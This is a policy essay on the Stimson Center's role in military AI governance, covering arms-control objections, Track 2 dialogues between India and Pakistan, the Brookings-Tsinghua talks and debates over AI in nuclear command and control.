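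In *The power of context*, Natasha Crampton gave Microsoft's account of the results. Several fellows went to Paris in 2025 for an international AI summit, where Microsoft recorded conversations with them about what would help people in their regions adopt AI. She also promised case studies by the fellows on Stimson's website. One fellow, Narun Popattanachai, was leading the Thai government's reform of its electronic transactions law. Another, Branka Panic, runs an organisation called AI for Peace and works on tools against hate speech in conflict zones. Panic's work comes closest to security, but the fellowship is not a programme on military AI.

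The fellowship gives Microsoft contact with people who advise governments or write their laws. Crampton described it as a source of feedback that helps the company develop products suited to other countries. Popattanachai told Microsoft that AI offered "more opportunities" than threats, a view that suits a company selling AI. He may well have held that view already, and nothing in either account suggests that Microsoft told the fellows what to conclude. Still, Microsoft's relationship with Stimson goes beyond a grant, because the two Microsoft employees who help run the programme also belong to Stimson's Alfred E. Loomis Council.

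In an essay for SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun explain why governments should be careful about company involvement in general. They define the danger as a form of regulatory capture, in which consultation turns into undue influence over policies, norms and standards. Governments need companies' help because companies build most military AI and understand it better than diplomats do. States have insisted that they alone should make the decisions, but a government can keep the formal right to decide and still depend on companies to tell it what is possible. Blanchard and Bruun therefore think that states must set the terms on which companies take part and know enough to judge their advice.

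Blanchard and Bruun's essay is about how states deal with companies and does not criticise Stimson. Their reasoning is still relevant to the workshop's proposal to put companies on weapons-review committees, where a firm could help judge a product that it or a competitor hoped to sell. It also gives governments a reason to ask who funds the independent experts they consult instead of companies. Governments can check this for Stimson, because the centre publishes its donors.

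### Objections to the multilateral approach

Critics doubt that major powers will accept limits on military AI, that anyone could verify compliance, and that forums that need consensus can produce rules. Some add that rules would bind democracies more than their rivals. *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (Ford 2020) develops the points about verification and democracies most fully. Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, wrote it in response to campaigners for a ban. He and the other critics discussed here were writing about the multilateral approach in general, not about Stimson.

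The conduct of Russia and the United States in Geneva is good evidence that major powers will resist limits. Moodie and Zhang had already conceded that Russia would be "monumentally disinterested" in arms control after invading Ukraine. They were more hopeful about China, because an arms race would be expensive and Beijing likes to be seen as a responsible power. They also argued that smaller states can change what people consider acceptable, even when the major powers don't take part.

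Peczeli (2024) made a less ambitious proposal, that governments stop trying to limit the development of new technologies and restrain only the most destabilising uses. Some American defence figures accept restraint of this kind. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, told reporters in 2022 that all the competitors had an interest in avoiding systems that could independently order a pre-emptive strike. The 70-country statement of 2022 also suggests that Washington will endorse limits when the text does not specify whether they are binding.

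Verification is harder. Ford doubted that anyone could define an autonomous weapon clearly enough to ban it, since mines and ship defence guns have long chosen when to fire within limits set by people. If a weapon has a communications link, an inspector would have to read its software to know whether a person must approve each attack. Ford thought countries would never hand over that code. Even if they did, they could hide some of it, change it after inspection, or have a second program send the approval that a human was supposed to give.

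Lamberth and Scharre (2023), drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explained that openness can endanger even an honest government, because the information that proves compliance can also show an enemy where to strike. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless listed possible methods: intrusive inspections, limits on externally visible features such as size and payload, and restrictions on computing hardware. These might work in some cases, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, so limits on visible features would not meet Ford's objection unless they covered both. Moodie and Zhang had no technical solution either, but suggested that willing states try out transparency measures among themselves and promote those that prove useful.

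The complaint that consensus forums stall comes mostly from people who want rules. Løvold's account of Geneva is an example, and Moodie and Zhang wrote that unanimity allows the "tyranny of a single opponent". They preferred the approach of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose members used a majority vote to create a way to identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Ford, by contrast, defended the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons, arguing that it included all the major military powers, had agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, and needed time. He warned that moving the discussion elsewhere could make matters worse. His case for patience looks weaker after six more years, but the risk he saw in leaving is real. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

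Moodie and Zhang hoped that such a treaty might still change behaviour over time, as they thought the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had done. The laser example complicates the criticism of consensus, because states banned blinding lasers in 1995 through the CCW itself, which works by consensus.

Ford argues that if nobody can verify compliance with a ban, governments that respect the law will obey it and others will cheat or stay out. Russia and Syria had used chemical weapons despite belonging to a treaty with inspections. Campaigners could not make up for the lack of verification, because the governments most likely to cheat are also the least exposed to public pressure. A successful campaign might therefore disarm democracies and leave authoritarian states free to build the banned weapons.

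Moodie and Zhang replied to this only indirectly, by urging states to stop abstaining when others break the rules. Scharre gave a better answer, at least for some weapons, in his paper for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs workshop. An army has its own reasons to avoid a system that it can't control or that an enemy could hack, so it loses little by giving one up, even if a rival cheats. But Ford's objection still mostly holds for autonomous weapons that work well and win battles.

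Countries also do not always divide as Ford's argument assumes. Moodie and Zhang counted 33 contested votes in the First Committee in 2021. The United States and China differed on 26 of them, but Russia voted with the United States 15 times and with China 16 times. In Geneva in November 2026, the United States and Russia both resisted binding rules that Austria, Ireland and New Zealand wanted. But those three democracies are unlikely to be among the first to build such weapons, so they would give up less under a ban.

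## Unofficial diplomacy on nuclear risk and AI

Stimson began holding unofficial talks, or Track 2 dialogues, between Indians and Pakistanis about two decades before it set up its drone task force. This work has barely dealt with AI, and Brookings has held the best-known unofficial talks on AI and nuclear weapons.

### How an idea reaches officials

Michael Krepon, Stimson's co-founder, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Track II* (2018) that a workshop is only as good as its participants, who need to be close enough to power to pass an idea on but willing to depart from the official line. He once invited a very well-connected Indian diplomat, who sat apart and read a newspaper. Krepon also advised mixing newcomers with regulars and choosing subjects on which governments had not yet developed talking points.

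*Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye's study of unofficial dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia for the research organisation RAND, describes three stages by which such dialogues should influence policy. First, the organisers, often Westerners, introduce a small group of influential people to ideas about arms control. The participants then spread those ideas through the press, parliaments and local institutes. Finally, a government changes its doctrine or signs an agreement. Kaye found that efforts often faltered at the second stage, and that in South Asia only informal contacts carried ideas to officials. Participants sometimes take office themselves, as did a Pakistani general who had attended several dialogues and later became ambassador to Washington.

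Governments can use these talks at little risk. R. David Edelman, a former US official, pointed out in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials rarely have time to develop ideas at length, and that unofficial talks can do it for them with "total deniability". That deniability also makes the talks' influence hard to prove, because officials who can deny using an idea don't need to credit its source. The same retired generals and diplomats often attend several organisers' meetings, so even a participant may not know where an idea started.

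### Stimson's record in South Asia

The Stimson Center began working in South Asia in 1992, according to *Stimson's South Asia Programming to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*. Its staff offered India and Pakistan a set of confidence-building measures from the Cold War, which many Indians and Pakistanis regarded as a Western imposition. Stimson persisted, and hosted more than 70 visiting fellows from the two countries.

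The centre's claim that it "midwifed" every such measure the two governments have agreed to, including notice of exercises and military flights, cannot be right. India and Pakistan signed agreements on exercises and on military aircraft near the border in April 1991, the year before Stimson says it arrived. Krepon was more careful in 2018. He left out the 1988 agreement to exchange lists of nuclear facilities and said that "Stimson and others" had proposed the later measures.

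Stimson held its most ambitious meetings in 2002 and 2003, after an attack on India's parliament had brought India and Pakistan close to war. Both governments allowed the talks, which Krepon later described in an article for the Stimson Center. The participants, mostly former officials or officers, discussed how a militant attack could lead to war and how a conventional war could turn nuclear. The 2002 group endorsed a list of 37 tasks for the two governments, and the 2003 group worked through scenarios in which terrorists used a "dirty" bomb and then a crude nuclear device.

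These meetings produced far more expertise than policy. Feroz Khan, who spoke about missiles at the 2003 workshop, developed his talk into a paper with advice from Indians and Pakistanis, including a former army chief from each country. In 2010 a University of Ottawa dialogue issued an action plan that Krepon found indistinguishable from the lists Stimson had compiled eight years earlier. He blamed Indian and Pakistani leaders, who had not felt compelled to do more. He may have been right, but this reasoning never counts government inaction against the workshops, even though it credits them when governments act.

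### Tracing the missile-test agreement

The October 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan is the best test case for Stimson's influence. It requires each country to warn the other before testing a ballistic missile, so that neither mistakes a test for an attack. Stimson's 1998 report *Nuclear Risk-Reduction Measures in Southern Asia* made recommendations on the deployment and flight testing of missiles. Three months later, in February 1999, the two governments signed a memorandum at Lahore that promised notice of missile tests. According to the Arms Control Association, it also included other steps, such as exchanging information on nuclear doctrine. Stimson's 2003 workshop again called for missile measures, and official talks in June 2004 moved towards the final text.

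The timing is consistent with Stimson's influence. The resemblance is weaker evidence, because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1988 to notify each other of launches, and anyone who knew Cold War arms control could have suggested a similar agreement. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) still calls the 1988 agreement a model. Kaye lists the South Asian agreement among measures that began in unofficial talks. This is useful support from outside Stimson, but she was describing Track 2 in general. Other organisations were also active, including the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), whose working group produced the report *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in South Asia*.

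Fear of war may explain the agreement better than workshops do. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, fought in Kashmir in 1999 and nearly gone to war again in 2002. The Stanley Center has published the view that confidence-building measures between them typically follow outside pressure or a looming crisis. Stimson probably helped make the idea familiar to people with access to the negotiators, but no public evidence shows that the agreement would have come later or been different without Stimson.

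The agreement also does not cover cruise missile tests. After India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, analysts urged the two governments to extend notification to these tests. According to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*, no new measure followed.

### North Korea and New START

Stimson's North Korea programme, 38 North, is best known for analysing satellite images. Joel Wit, a former State Department official who co-founded it, also took part in unofficial meetings with North Korean diplomats, including one in Singapore in January 2015. But 38 North was then at Johns Hopkins University and moved to Stimson only in 2018, so those talks were not Stimson's work. New presidents in Washington and Seoul are a better explanation than the 2015 meeting for the nuclear negotiations that American and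 North Korean leaders began in 2018.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. Two days earlier, the Stimson Center and the Oppenheimer Project held an online roundtable, recorded as *Trialogue Live*, with three American and three Russian speakers. No Chinese expert spoke, although the Stimson project that hosted it covers all three countries. Feodor Voitolovsky, who heads a research institute in Moscow, said China had no interest in limits because its arsenal was still growing and was much smaller than the American and Russian ones.

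Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, 1,550 warheads and 700 delivery vehicles on each side, for another year. Matthew Bunn of Harvard wanted Washington to accept. He argued that a pause would do the United States little harm, since any build-up would take time to prepare, and he suggested voluntary exchanges of data and visits to make up for the missing inspections. The event came too late to have much chance of saving the treaty. It was also public, and Rita Guenther of the National Academies, who has run unofficial talks with Russians for years, told the audience that some of these issues need quiet discussion.

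AI came up only briefly. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at Voitolovsky's institute, said that Russia worried less about any single technology than about several working together. He said AI could connect American sensors, conventional missiles and missile defences so well that someone in Washington might believe a first strike would succeed.

In January 2024, Stimson's 38 North published Hyuk Kim's survey of North Korean AI research, which covered work on war-game simulations and nuclear reactor safety. A search found no Stimson-led dialogue on AI and nuclear weapons, though it could have missed a private one. Other organisations have held such dialogues. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) describes a meeting of non-government experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and the Institute for Security and Technology, in California,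 has also worked on the subject.

### Brookings and Tsinghua

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began talks on AI and national security in October 2019. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the talks, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Xiao, Sun and colleagues counted 14 rounds by June 2026.

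Several participants explained their methods in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought these were among the most useful papers. A country that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers has a reason to cut corners on safety, and the memos made that belief harder to defend.

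The teams also worked through imagined crises, some of which involved nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote hers so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, and in some games Americans and Chinese played on the same side. The teams chose different scenarios, and each team's choices showed what it feared most. In August 2024 the two institutions published a joint glossary of AI terms.

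Despite five years of unofficial dialogue, the American and Chinese governments arrived at their first official talks on AI, in May 2024, with different expectations of the agenda. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called the meeting "shambolic".

### The Biden-Xi statement

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that the Tsinghua dialogue had laid the groundwork. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said only that the participants had agreed on this aim and that the presidents had then endorsed it.

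The dialogue's ideas could plausibly have reached the White House through Kahl, who had been under secretary of defence for policy until 2023. But the United States, Britain and France had already pledged to follow a similar principle in 2022, and American officials had publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. The Brookings commentary quotes no official who credits the talks. If the talks made a difference, it was probably by making Beijing more willing to join a commitment that Washington had already made.

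AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) makes the more basic objection that Biden and Xi found it easy to rule out something "they would never have considered anyway". Leaders don't give up the most important decision they could face, and China's rules reserve it for the chairman of the Central Military Commission. A study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI products found none for making nuclear decisions. The essay argues that governments should instead limit hypersonic weapons, which could cut the time for a decision from as much as half an hour to a few minutes.

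If this is right, the dialogue may have changed what two presidents said without changing what their armed forces would do. The statement could still be useful, because neither country can inspect the other's command system. The Brookings commentary defends it with an example from September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. An AI system following the doctrine of the time might have recommended retaliation. But Petrov's job was to assess a warning, and the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

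That leaves most of nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, the systems through which leaders receive warnings, decide and send orders. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, one speaker argued for using AI in almost all of NC3 except the authority to release weapons, though she admitted to exaggerating for the debate. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, also thought a complete ban unrealistic. He wanted the two countries to break the process into steps and agree on which uses to forbid. CNAS (2026) urged Washington to move talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume official talks on AI. The Center for American Progress expected the talks to take place in September (*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

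### Which forum should discuss AI

Sun also hoped that other nuclear powers and the UN would take up the principle. Lindsay Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, warned against discussing AI at meetings of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or of its five recognised nuclear powers, because governments there could tie it to older disputes. A state might, for instance, refuse to discuss AI in its command system until its rivals accepted limits on the missiles that threaten its forces. Russia had already refused arms control talks because of the war in Ukraine. Rand preferred a separate group with technical experts, modelled on the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons. It could begin with narrow subjects, such as using AI to read satellite images when checking treaty compliance.

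By contrast, the European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) recommended that the European Union bring AI into the NPT framework. Supporters hope that shared concern about AI will revive talks that have stalled on everything else. Their one good precedent is the American, British and French pledge of 2022, which was made for that year's NPT review conference and survived the conference's failure.

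The 2026 review also failed, the third in a row to do so, and New START, the treaty under which American and Russian officials used to meet, has expired. Both events support Rand's view that the old forums are in poor condition, but they also leave less agreement for a dispute over AI to damage. Her alternative looks weaker than it did in 2024, because the CCW talks she took as a model have still produced no binding rules. A new forum also might not keep the subjects apart. Stefanovich feared AI because it could improve missile defence and conventional missiles, so Russian diplomats would probably raise all three wherever they met.

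Another drawback of the NPT is that any agreement its members reached about AI would not bind the countries Stimson knows best. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. An unofficial dialogue could include Indians and Pakistanis from the start, and Stimson already has many of the contacts it would need.
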